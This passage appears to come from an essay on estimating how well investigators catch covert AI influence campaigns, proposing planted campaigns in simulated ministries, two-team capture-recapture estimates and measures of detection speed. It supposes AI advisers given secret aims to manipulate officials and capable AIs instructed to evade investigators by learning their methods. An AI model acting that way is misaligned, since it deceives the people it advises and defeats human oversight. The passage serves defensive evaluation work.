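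Researchers could get a better estimate by planting campaigns themselves. They could run simulated ministries with participants who had consented to a study that might involve deception, give some of the AI advisers a secret aim, and ask investigators to find those advisers. If the investigators found 19 out of 20, the true detection rate would probably be above 75 percent for campaigns of that kind. Some of the ministries should have no manipulated advisers, to show how often the investigators raise false alarms. The investigators should not know the secret aims in advance, because nobody would tell them what to look for in a real case.

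For real campaigns, two teams could search independently and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 30 campaigns, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's campaigns, which suggests that it finds about half of all campaigns and that there are about 40 in total. Between them, the teams have found 35, so they have missed about five. If only three campaigns were on both lists, the same reasoning would suggest that there were about 200 in total and that the teams had missed about 153.

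This method assumes that all campaigns are about equally easy to find. But both teams would tend to find the clumsy ones, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The estimate would be most likely to leave out the most skilful persuaders. Planted campaigns would therefore have to include some run by the most capable AI available, instructed to avoid detection and given enough time to learn how the investigators work.

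The speed of detection matters as well as the rate, since the Internet Research Agency's rallies came to light only after the election. A test should record how many people a planted campaign had influenced, or how many decisions it had changed, by the time someone noticed it. It should also record whether those people changed their minds back, and whether officials reversed their decisions, once they learned of the campaign.
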